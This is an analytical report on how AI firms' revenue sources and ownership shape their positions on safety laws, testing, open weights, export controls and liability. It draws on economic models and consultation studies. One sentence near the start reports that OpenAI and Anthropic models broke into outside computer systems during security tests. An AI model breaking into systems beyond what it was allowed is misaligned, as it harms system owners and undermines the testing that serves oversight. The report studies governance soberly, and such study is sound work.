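# How commercial business models shape AI firms' participation in safety governance

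## How AI firms earn money and where they meet safety rules

AI safety governance consists of the laws, standards, commitments and tests that governments and companies use to limit harm from AI systems. Some of these are legally binding, and the rest are voluntary. The firms that build the systems play a large part in shaping this governance. They comment on bills, supply draft text, pay lobbyists, send engineers to standards committees and open their models to government testers, though occasionally a firm declines to take part. Some AI firms charge companies for each use of a model, while others sell advertising or the chips that models run on. This report examines how far the way a firm earns money explains what it does about safety rules.

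In the last week of July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, the heads of several firms published policy proposals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares these proposals, and their differences show why people ask whether a firm's business model shapes its position on safety rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells closed models that customers can use only through the developer's or a partner's service, asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, an advertising company that has given models away, wanted as many people as possible to have powerful AI.

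Each man recommended a policy that suited his company's sales, which is suggestive but weak evidence that commercial interest shaped his view. Axios describes the dispute as one between theories of danger, and someone who sincerely held one of those theories might well have built a company around it. Firms' positions also match their business models only loosely. Huang rallied Google and OpenAI behind his letter in favour of open weights, though both firms keep their best models closed.

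### What the firms sell

In this report, a business model means how a firm earns or expects to earn money, including what it sells, who it sells to, and what it gives away to help sell it.

Anthropic comes closest to a pure case of metered access. It keeps its models on servers it controls and charges customers by usage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and Anthropic expects usage-based payment to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue. The buyers are mostly businesses, whose share an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put at roughly 80%. Five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

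A developer that meters access to its model runs every request on machines it controls, so it can log or refuse requests and cut customers off. It can therefore already do what a law requiring monitoring for misuse would demand. A law requiring months of testing before release would delay its revenue, because an unreleased model earns nothing. Since the same business model can make one safety rule cheap to follow and another expensive, the hypothesis that "closed developers favour regulation" is too coarse to test.

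Consumer subscriptions work differently because most users never pay. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies a little over a billion people use it for free, and advertising is one way to earn money from them. OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in early 2026, days after Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial about its own chatbot having no ads, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. By the end of the year, OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion.

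OpenAI was more clearly the consumer firm and Anthropic the business firm a year or two ago. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, citing OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, reports that business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter of 2026. If business models drive behaviour, the two firms' behaviour should have been growing more similar.

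Advertising is the main business of Google and Meta, and their AI models support it. Advertising income grows with the number of users, the time they spend and what the firm knows about them. Rules on privacy, on minors or on products that encourage compulsive use therefore affect this income directly. Rules on catastrophic misuse of a model affect it much less, unless they delay a feature.

Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power and resell other firms' models. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud provider earns money from closed models it does not own, but it also hosts open-weight models and develops competitors to both. Anthropic warned investors that its distributors might favour their own products. The same safety statute can apply to a cloud provider as a developer,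 as a host and as a deployer (a firm that builds a product or service on a model, often another firm's).

Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. Cheap, plentiful models are what economists call a complement to chips, meaning they raise demand for chips. The more people run models, the more chips they need. A chip seller has little reason to care whose models people run, but export controls take away customers outright.

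Open-weight release is hard to call a business model on its own, since a developer cannot meter the use of a file that anyone can copy. It makes commercial sense when it supports another business. Nvidia's free models help it sell chips. Mistral, a French developer, sells hosting, customization and access to its closed models alongside the free ones. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money elsewhere, and a free alternative weakened rivals that charged for theirs. Open-weight release also limits which safety rules a developer can follow. Axios notes that once the weights are out, no company can monitor, restrict or recall them. An open-weight developer can therefore comply with a duty to test before release, but not with a duty to shut off a dangerous user afterwards.

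### Revenue, ownership and who owns whom

The revenue figures for these firms vary considerably in quality. Blake reports that Brockman put the revenue of OpenAI, a private company, at roughly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the same figure, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed people for a figure of $50 billion in "annualized" revenue at the end of November, which OpenAI calculates by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Four times the third-quarter figure is only $40 billion. Both figures can be right, since revenue at the end of a growing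 quarter is higher than the quarter's average, but only the quarterly figure measures sales that have happened. Blake reports that an earlier annualized figure of about $70 billion fell to $50 billion partly because of a different accounting treatment, which is a reason to be cautious about the metric.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers the company's securities filing, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, covers the same filing and stresses the slowdown in growth. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones, so the quarterly figures deserve slightly less trust than the annual figure for 2025. Alphabet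 (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia publish audited accounts every year.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is the odd one. It now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes. Its largest visible source of income is a competitor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that extend into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

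| Firm | Main source of revenue | Release policy | Ownership form | Revenue and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and metered access, about half from businesses; some advertising | Leading models closed; a few open-weight | Private public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | $10bn, July–September 2026; **unaudited**, from OpenAI's president, per Blake |
| Anthropic | Metered access, mostly for businesses | Closed | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | $16.96bn, July–September 2026; interim, treat as **unaudited**; from Financial Express |
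| Google | Advertising; also cloud computing | Leading models closed; smaller open-weight ones | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | About $403bn (Alphabet), 2025; audited |
| Microsoft | Software subscriptions and cloud computing | Mostly resells others' closed models; small open-weight ones | Listed company | About $282bn, year to June 2025; audited |
| Meta | Advertising | Mixed | Listed company under its founder's voting control | About $201bn, 2025; audited |
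| xAI | Computing capacity for Anthropic; Grok subscriptions; advertising on X | Current models closed; some older ones open-weight | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | No separate figure; contract with Anthropic worth up to about $3.1bn a month, per Hindustan Times |
| Mistral | Business contracts, hosting and metered access | Mixed, many open-weight | Private company | No figure comparable with the others |
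| Nvidia | Chips for data centres | Open-weight | Listed company | About $216bn, year to January 2026; audited |

Differences between firms that seem to come from how they earn revenue could instead come from how they are owned. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the most elaborate ownership arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects directors who will make up a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the terms as letting founders and employees together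 overrule the trust.

A benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its mission lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it probably does not force them to in any particular case. Enforcement is also weak. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, pointed out in 2025 that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, while Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not give its attorney general independent standing to do so. Anthropic combines closed models, business customers, a benefit trust and founders who left OpenAI to work on safety. Any of these could explain a given policy position, and there are too few firms to separate their effects by comparison alone.

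The eight firms in the table also have financial ties to each other, so counting them as eight separate observations would overstate the evidence. Nvidia, Google and the chipmaker AMD were among the companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private placement alongside its stock-market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. OpenAI is a major customer of Nvidia. Nvidia, whose head was the leading advocate of open weights in July 2026, therefore depends heavily on companies that sell closed models.

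### Where firms meet safety rules

AI firms encounter safety rules most visibly in statutes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both place duties on developers of the most capable models, and under both laws those duties depend partly on the developer's business model. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation and have annual revenue over $500 million. The AI Act exempts free open-weight models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". A firm's revenue and release policy can thus determine whether a rule applies to it, whatever the firm's attitude toward the rule. In the United States, a federal law can also displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, and much of the lobbying concerns which level of government writes the rules.

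A firm can try to influence a statute when staff draft the bill, when committees amend it, when a governor decides whether to sign it, when an agency writes the detailed regulations, and later in court. Consultations take place during the drafting stages, when an agency or legislature publishes questions or a draft and invites anyone to reply in writing. Many of the replies become public, which makes them convenient for researchers. Private meetings on the same draft may matter more, but they leave far less evidence.

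A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law requires a firm to make. Leading developers made such commitments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Firms often help write the promises they sign, and the usual penalty for breaking one is embarrassment. Some promises depend on what others do. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models falls between a promise and a law, because developers may refuse to sign it but are still bound by the duties in the AI Act.

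A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, then describes how the developer will test for it and what protections must be in place before a model with that capability goes on sale. The developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests and can revise the thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (firms that train models at or near the highest capability of the day) to publish a framework and follow it, but they still largely choose what it contains.

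Standards bodies do slower and more technical work. Their committees of experts, many of them company employees, write standards for how to assess a risk or run a test. These standards start out voluntary but can later gain legal force. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows a standard the EU has formally recognized is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Taking part requires years of staff time, which favours firms that can spare the staff. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new body of this kind in July 2026. Industry would fund it, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules.

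Government testing is newer. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. They have mostly done this by agreement with developers, who have had a say in which version the testers see, how long they can test it, and which safeguards are switched off. Granting access is therefore a form of participation, but outsiders find it hard to judge because a firm can say it gave the government access whether the testers had an afternoon or a month.

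In all these places, firms broadly do four things with rules. They shape them through comments, testimony, draft text, lobbying, lawsuits and campaign money. They agree to them by signing a code or giving testers access. They follow them, which may mean paying for safeguards or holding back a finished model. Or they avoid them by refusing to sign, staying out of a market, or working to prevent the rule from being adopted. One firm can do several of these at once, and it's not always obvious whose actions count as the firm's. OpenAI told its staff in early 2026 that it would not fund super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), but Gold reports that the company's president and several of its top investors gave heavily to one that opposes state AI laws.

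### Influence, capture and what anyone can measure

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This charge is common in arguments about AI policy. Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Anyone claiming capture therefore needs to show both that the outcome is against the public interest and that industry influence caused it.

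Regulatory capture requires both that a firm influenced a rule and that its influence left the public worse off. Influence can also improve a rule. For example, a developer's engineer might tell an agency that nobody can run a proposed test on a half-trained model, leading the agency to move the test to a later date. Legislators can also write a bad law without any help from a firm. To prove his charge, Sacks would need to show that state legislators acted as they did because of Anthropic, and that their laws leave the public worse off than the alternative would have. Evidence that Anthropic likes the laws, or even profits from them, doesn't establish either point. The same standard applies to accusations from the other side. If Congress displaces state AI laws after a well-funded industry campaign, the campaign's existence does not prove capture.

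The definition of regulatory capture does not include motive. A firm's sincerity does not determine whether the rules it lobbies for help or harm the public. "Public interest" is the difficult term in the definition, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about which outcomes are bad. Evidence of influence is much easier to find than evidence of harm to the public interest, so claims of capture are likely to rely on it too heavily.

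A firm's statements, its conduct, and the resulting policy can each change without the others, so it helps to consider them separately. In safety testing, for example, Amodei's call for a mandatory test is a statement. Anthropic's conduct is whether it admits outside testers and holds back a model that fails. The policy outcome is whether a legislature requires testing, and with what exemptions.

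Statements are the easiest evidence to produce and collect, but false ones carry different risks depending on where they appear. A false claim in a blog post may do some damage to a firm's reputation, while a material misstatement in a US share prospectus exposes it to lawsuits from investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even this warning is hard to interpret. Companies have a legal reason to over-warn in a prospectus, because investors who knew of a risk have a weaker claim later. However, thezvi read the same filing and thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

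A firm's conduct is better evidence of its beliefs when it is a costly signal, meaning an act that requires the firm to give something up and that it would be unlikely to take if its stated belief were false. Anthropic's gift of $20 million to a political group that campaigns for AI regulation is a weaker signal than its size suggests, because it came to less than half a percent of the previous year's revenue and a firm that privately expected to gain from regulation would have had the same reason to give. Observers can learn most from an act when the firm's stated belief conflicts with its commercial interest.

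Many parties shape a law, so a clause that matches a firm's request word for word may also match the requests of a dozen other groups, or the legislator's own first draft. To credit the firm with the clause, a researcher needs at least the successive drafts, the date of the firm's request and some idea of who else was asking for it.

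## What economic models predict firms will want from regulation

Almost any position on a safety rule can look self-interested in hindsight. A critic can say that a developer supports mandatory testing to burden its rivals, or opposes it to save money. An economic model is harder to fit to whichever position a firm took, because the modeler has to state beforehand which firms gain from which rule, and why. The models below all assume that firms maximize profit. That is probably not true of every AI firm, but it gives a baseline for judging what firms do.

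Five mechanisms connect how an AI firm earns money to the rules it should want. Several can apply to one firm at once, and they don't always lead it to want the same rules.

### Fixed costs and small rivals

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out their own regulation, which works mainly for their benefit. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to control the entry of new competitors. Newcomers can claim a share of a cash subsidy, and Stigler thought this was why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to money. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

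Stigler wrote about licences and quotas, but the AI version of his argument concerns compliance costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every frontier developer $20 million a year in evaluation staff, lawyers and auditors. A firm with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a firm with $100 million would spend 20%. That difference alone might lead the large firm to support the rule.

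A revenue threshold for coverage removes most of this advantage. If the rule applies only above $500 million in revenue, as the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 do, the $100 million firm pays nothing, and the hardest-hit firm is the one just above the threshold, which pays 4%. A large developer that wanted the rule as a barrier would therefore oppose the threshold, so a developer's position on small-firm exemptions is one of the better clues to its motive. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small firms in this way. The original oil import quotas let the smallest refineries import the equivalent of 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%.

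The argument also assumes that compliance costs stay fixed as a firm grows, which is doubtful for any rule that delays a release. Suppose a new model would raise the $40 billion firm's revenue by a tenth. Each week of delay then costs the firm about $77 million in lost revenue, nearly four times its yearly compliance bill. The rivals a frontier developer worries about most also have billions in revenue, so they can pay $20 million as easily as it can.

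Stigler's own evidence was thinner than his reputation suggests. He compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, so that trucks threatened them less. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with railroads and 14,000 pounds for trucks that did not. These patterns fit the idea that interests shape rules, but they reflect farmers' interests as well as railroads'. According to an essay in ProMarket, Stigler ran only basic regressions without robustness checks and claimed no more than a "modicum" of evidence. Soon after his study, in the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States dismantled much of its regulation of entry and prices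 in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. This should not have happened if industries reliably got and kept the regulation they wanted.

### Cheap complements and free models

Stigler also observed that an industry will try to use the state against its substitutes and in favour of its complements. Butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine and encourage the baking of bread. A free open-weight model is a substitute for the metered access that some companies sell to their closed models, and a complement to the chips that other companies sell.

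If a hospital has $100,000 to spend on an AI service and the developer charges $60,000 for the model, $40,000 is left for computing. If the model is free, the hospital can spend the whole budget on computing, and more of the money goes to the chip seller. The chip seller should therefore oppose a rule that makes it illegal or expensive to release model weights, even if it never releases a model itself.

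Christopher Foster of the University of Manchester applies similar reasoning to developers that give models away. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) calls releases that serve some other goal of the firm "strategic market openness." OpenAI's business goal is a leading model, while for Meta, he suggests, advanced AI may be a tool for running social networks. Mark Zuckerberg has given a reason of this kind himself, saying that if other companies standardize on Meta's software, Meta can more easily build their innovations into its own products. Google's free TensorFlow library, which programmers use to build AI models, works especially well with Google's chips and so drew customers to its cloud. Google and OpenAI have also released lightweight models, which Foster compares to the free version of a paid app.

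Firms that give models away often keep some control through the licence. Meta's Llama licence, for example, let companies use the model without a fee only if they had fewer than 700 million users, and barred them from using its output to train other language models. Those terms don't burden ordinary customers and mainly restrict Meta's competitors. They make it more plausible that openness was a commercial strategy, though a firm could sincerely believe in open models and still not want to help its largest rivals.

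Foster concludes that firms have lasting reasons to release models openly. He draws on licences, audits of models and firms' public explanations, but does not measure whether openness was profitable. The incentive is weakened because a chip seller or an advertising company benefits from cheap models no matter who trains them, so it would rather someone else paid for the training. And if a firm comes to see its model as a product to sell, releasing the weights gives that product away. Meta now keeps some of its models closed, as one would expect if it had come to see them this way. Nvidia also has mixed interests, since a rule against open weights might help its customers that sell closed models raise money for more chips, while reducing demand from everyone else.

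### Customers who pay for safety

A business that builds a service on someone else's model can lose money when the model misbehaves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes how much the developer will spend on safety because of such losses. The running example is competing travel agencies that all use one provider's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it hurts the agency's reputation rather than the provider's.

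The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains separately with each agency over the access fee. Each agency can then do more safety training with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. Tsoy solves the game starting from the last stage, because each decision depends on what the players expect later.

An agency's cost per unit of sales is

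cost = a + b / E^β

where E is the effective amount of safety training behind the agency's chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents at the baseline level of safety, and β describes how quickly training reduces accidents. Early training prevents many accidents and later training prevents fewer. E combines the agency's own training with the provider's, but discounts the provider's, because general-purpose data suits the agency's task less well.

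Each agency trains until the next bit of training costs as much as the accidents it would prevent, which sets a target for total safety. If the target is 10, the agency adds 6 when the provider supplies 4, and 3 when the provider supplies 7. The final product becomes safer only when the provider goes past 10, and at that point the agency does no safety work.

A provider that pays nothing for accidents still has a reason to spend on safety, because the agencies that buy its model will pay more for a safer one. But it gets only part of the value it creates. If bargaining gives it half, a dollar of safety training worth $1.50 to all the agencies combined brings in 75 cents in fees, so the provider doesn't spend the dollar. The agencies would pay for the training as a group, but each negotiates its own fee, so nobody arranges it. The problem shrinks as more agencies buy the model, since the provider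 can train once and sell the result to all of them.

Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges for usage at cost and adds a flat subscription fee than when it profits from a markup on each token (the unit of text used to meter usage). A markup per token raises the agency's cost of each sale and weakens it against competitors, so the agency will agree to pay less in total. With five agencies selling fairly similar trips (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a provider with a per-token markup recovers about 14% less of the value of its safety work. Metered access to a closed model is therefore not quite the best arrangement for safety, even under the assumptions most favourable to it.

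Competition has opposing effects on agencies' safety efforts. An agency that has fewer accidents gains partly by taking business from the others, which is no gain to the industry, so agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. But adding more agencies leaves each with less profit to protect, which lowers its safety target.

Tsoy then introduces regulation. A minimum safety standard for the agencies' chatbots has no effect unless it exceeds the agencies' own target, in which case it raises safety. A minimum for the provider's model never reduces the safety of the final product. Strict standards of either kind lower profits and could drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to do without AI. But a moderate requirement on the provider raises the industry's total profit as long as the agencies still do some safety work of their own.

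That extra profit goes to the agencies. The provider had already chosen the level of training that was best for itself, so a requirement to do more must leave it worse off. Deployers should therefore favour mandatory testing of the models they buy, and the developers selling to them should be less keen. Business customers give a developer a reason to make its product safer but not, by themselves, a reason to want a law. This matters for the common claim that Anthropic supports regulation because businesses buy its models.

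The bigger limitation is that customers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people. A bank will pay for a chatbot that does not invent loan terms, but it gains nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because the victims would be people outside the contract. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and models only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are alike, that access to AI does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

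### Putting the duty on someone else

If deployers want developers to be regulated, developers might want the same for deployers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how a developer could profit from rules for deployers, and how those rules could leave the public with a less safe product.

Their game has a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it for a particular use. The two first bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, so safer products sell better. Each player's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the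 specialist or both before play begins.

In the model's simplest case, one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. If the players split revenue evenly, each improves safety by 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving 0.1875. The next table uses the model's formulas to show the effects of different rules under the same even split.

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
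|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the product's safety level is already 0.5, requiring the specialist to reach 0.49 lets the generalist stop doing safety work, because the specialist must now supply all 0.49 or leave the market. The generalist's payoff rises, while the specialist's falls almost to zero. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a regulator who meant only to preserve existing safety could reduce it by up to a quarter.

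The split would probably not stay even under such a rule. When Laufer and colleagues let the players choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff, the generalist takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work. Its payoff is 0.37, roughly double what it earned without the rule, while the specialist's payoff is zero. Final safety is still 0.49. They prove that for any fixed split in which both players get a share, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the players invest in performance as well as safety, and found that a minimum again backfired when it was slightly below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

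Tsoy finds no backfiring because the agencies in that model have a target for total safety and make up the difference whenever the provider does less. The specialist in the other model adds the same improvement whatever the generalist has done, unless a rule forces it to add more. The two papers therefore disagree on a factual question, whether deployers compensate when developers cut back. Deployers probably do so at least partly for rude or inaccurate chatbots, by adding filters and checks, but they can do much less about a dangerous capability inside a model they did not train.

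Tsoy also gives a reason to doubt that firms care much about where the law places liability. If a legislature moves part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and everyone's safety spending and profit stay the same. A real developer cannot always do this, because its contracts may fix the price, or a single accident may cost more than the customer or the developer can pay. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise. Liability for what users do with a model should therefore worry open-weight developers far more than closed ones, and this prediction does not depend on anyone's views about the benefits of openness.

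Neither paper includes the public as a player. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity that customers pay for, and their model has only one generalist developer, with no competitors. They show that a developer would profit from rules on uses rather than on models, but not that developers know this or lobby because of it.

### Rules that bind everyone

In the last row of the table above, both players are better off with strict rules than with none. They could have made the same improvements voluntarily, but neither could trust the other to do so. If the generalist reached 0.5 because it relied on the specialist's promise, the specialist would earn the most by breaking that promise and stopping at 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.3125, and the generalist would earn 0.125, which is less than it earned before. Laufer and colleagues conclude that rational developers might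 seek regulation because it makes the promise enforceable.

Competing developers can face the same difficulty. Suppose two firms each have a new model and must decide whether to test it thoroughly before release. The numbers are profits, with firm A's first.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A skips testing** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A earns 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A earns 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both skip and each earns 2. Each would have earned 3 if both had tested.

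Suppose the law imposes a penalty of 3 for skipping testing. A firm that skips then earns 2 if the other firm tests and loses 1 if the other skips. A firm that tests earns 3 if the other tests and 1 if the other skips, so both firms test. Neither pays the penalty, and each earns 3 instead of the 2 it earned without the law. A profit-maximizing firm could therefore lobby sincerely for a rule that restricts it.

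With an expected penalty of 1.5, a firm would still skip testing if it expected its rival to test, but would test if it expected its rival to skip, so the likely result is that only one firm tests. Any expected penalty above 2 makes both firms test. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 4 to achieve this.

Firms that compete in the same market year after year can also keep each other testing without a law, by punishing any firm that skips a test. If each would respond to a violation by never testing again, both will keep testing as long as they can see whether the other has tested and value next year's profit at least two-thirds as much as this year's. A firm that expects the race to end soon, or that cannot check its rival's claims, has more reason to want a law.

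This mechanism fails if the rule does not cover the rival. When A must test and B is beyond the law's reach, A earns 1, less than the 2 it earned with no law. A firm in this position should prefer national rules to state ones, and should also want some way to restrain foreign competitors. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic promises to slow down if the rest of the industry does, which is the kind of offer the game predicts. The payoffs are also open to dispute, since a firm far enough ahead to earn 4 in an unrestrained race would not want an agreement that earns it 3.

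A large developer can have reason to ask for mandatory testing whether it wants to burden small rivals or restrain close ones, but the details of its request should differ with the motive. A firm trying to keep out newcomers wants high fixed costs and no exemption for small companies. If a firm instead fears losing ground to its main competitors by being careful alone, it wants strong enforcement against them and has little reason to care whether a start-up is exempt. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic fits the first kind of request much better than the second.

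### What each business model should lead a firm to want

Malcolm Murray, who writes about AI risk management, has argued that risk management benefits when AI firms' business models diverge. The testing game suggests one way this could be true. If one developer sells to banks and another sells advertising, a firm that delays a month to test loses fewer customers to one that doesn't. Suppose that when only one firm tests, both earn 2.5 instead of 1 and 5. Testing is then the better choice whatever the other firm does, even without a penalty. Firms with different business models are also less likely to lobby as the single industry Stigler pictured.

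Differences in how AI firms earn money will make it harder for them to agree on a common rule. The benefit of these differences may not last, because OpenAI's growing sales to businesses are making it more like Anthropic.

The formal papers cover testing and liability but not chip export controls or preemption, so predictions about those are more speculative. Export controls resemble the tariffs that Stigler treated as a form of entry control. They weaken foreign developers by denying them chips, which helps American developers but deprives chip sellers of customers. Preemption would save money for every firm that sells nationally, because each could follow one rule instead of fifty. But a firm that wants its rivals bound by strict rules has a reason to hesitate, because a weak federal law could displace strict state laws. It should prefer floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws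 survive, to a federal law that sets a low maximum.

Most firms belong in more than one row of the following table. Google, for instance, sells advertising, cloud computing and access to closed models, and these businesses lead to conflicting predictions about whether it will support limits on open-weight models. Such a firm can take either side without contradicting the theory, so its position is weak evidence for or against the theory. Nvidia's position on export controls is a much better test of whether commercial interest predicts what a firm wants, but nobody would be surprised if the prediction came true.

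| Business model | Pre-release testing | Limits on open weights | Chip export controls | Liability | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access to closed models, mostly for businesses | For, if it binds close rivals and causes little delay | For: free models are substitutes | For: foreign rivals get fewer chips | Prefers that deployers carry it, but can raise fees if not | For a strict federal rule; against a weak one that displaces strict state laws |
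| Consumer subscriptions and advertising on closed models | Lukewarm: delay is costly and users rarely see the benefit | Mildly for | For | Against: no deployer stands between it and the user | For |
| Advertising, with models given away | Against if it delays release; otherwise tolerant | Against | Small stake | Strongly against for misuse of released models | For |
| Cloud computing | For, if the duty falls on developers | Mildly against: it hosts open models too | Against where it loses foreign business | Prefers that developers or deployers carry it | For |
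| Chips | Small stake, unless it slows demand | Against: free models are complements | Strongly against | Small stake | Mildly for |
| Open-weight models, with paid hosting and customization | Against without an exemption for small firms | Strongly against | Depends on its country | Strongly against: a free model has no fee to raise | For, if the federal rule exempts it |
| Services built on others' models (deployers) | For, if the duty falls on developers | Against: free models push access fees down | Small stake | Prefers that developers carry it | For |

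## Studies of consultation submissions and hearings

Consultation submissions are useful for checking whether firms ask for what the economic models predict, because they identify the firm making each request. Researchers have used published submissions and testimony to legislators to compare what different groups want from AI regulation. Most of these studies compare business with all other groups, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether an advertising company wants different rules from a company that sells access to a closed model.

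### How researchers turn text into data

Studies of consultations differ in which submissions they keep. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, studied the 1,216 replies to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on the plans that became the AI Act. They excluded 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Companies and business associations sent about 40% of the remaining 505. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, began with all 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan, a policy document that the White House was preparing in early 2025. They excluded only 485 as frivolous, off-topic or vague. Technology companies and venture capital firms sent less than 3% of the rest.

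Thousands of individuals wrote to the White House, while Tallberg and colleagues had removed individuals from their sample, so the gap between 40% and 3% does not mean that business took more interest in Europe. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, links each government's outreach and consultation design to differences in who replied. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the replies and firms about 24%.

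Carvão and colleagues prompted a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort commenters into three groups. "Big Tech" meant sixteen named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but also Uber and Verizon. "Small Tech" covered all other technology companies and venture capital firms. "Civil Society" covered everyone else, including trade associations and large companies outside technology, so the US Chamber of Commerce and PepsiCo count as civil society in the machine-coded data. Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, is not among the sixteen, so any comment from it would fall under Small Tech according to the prompt.

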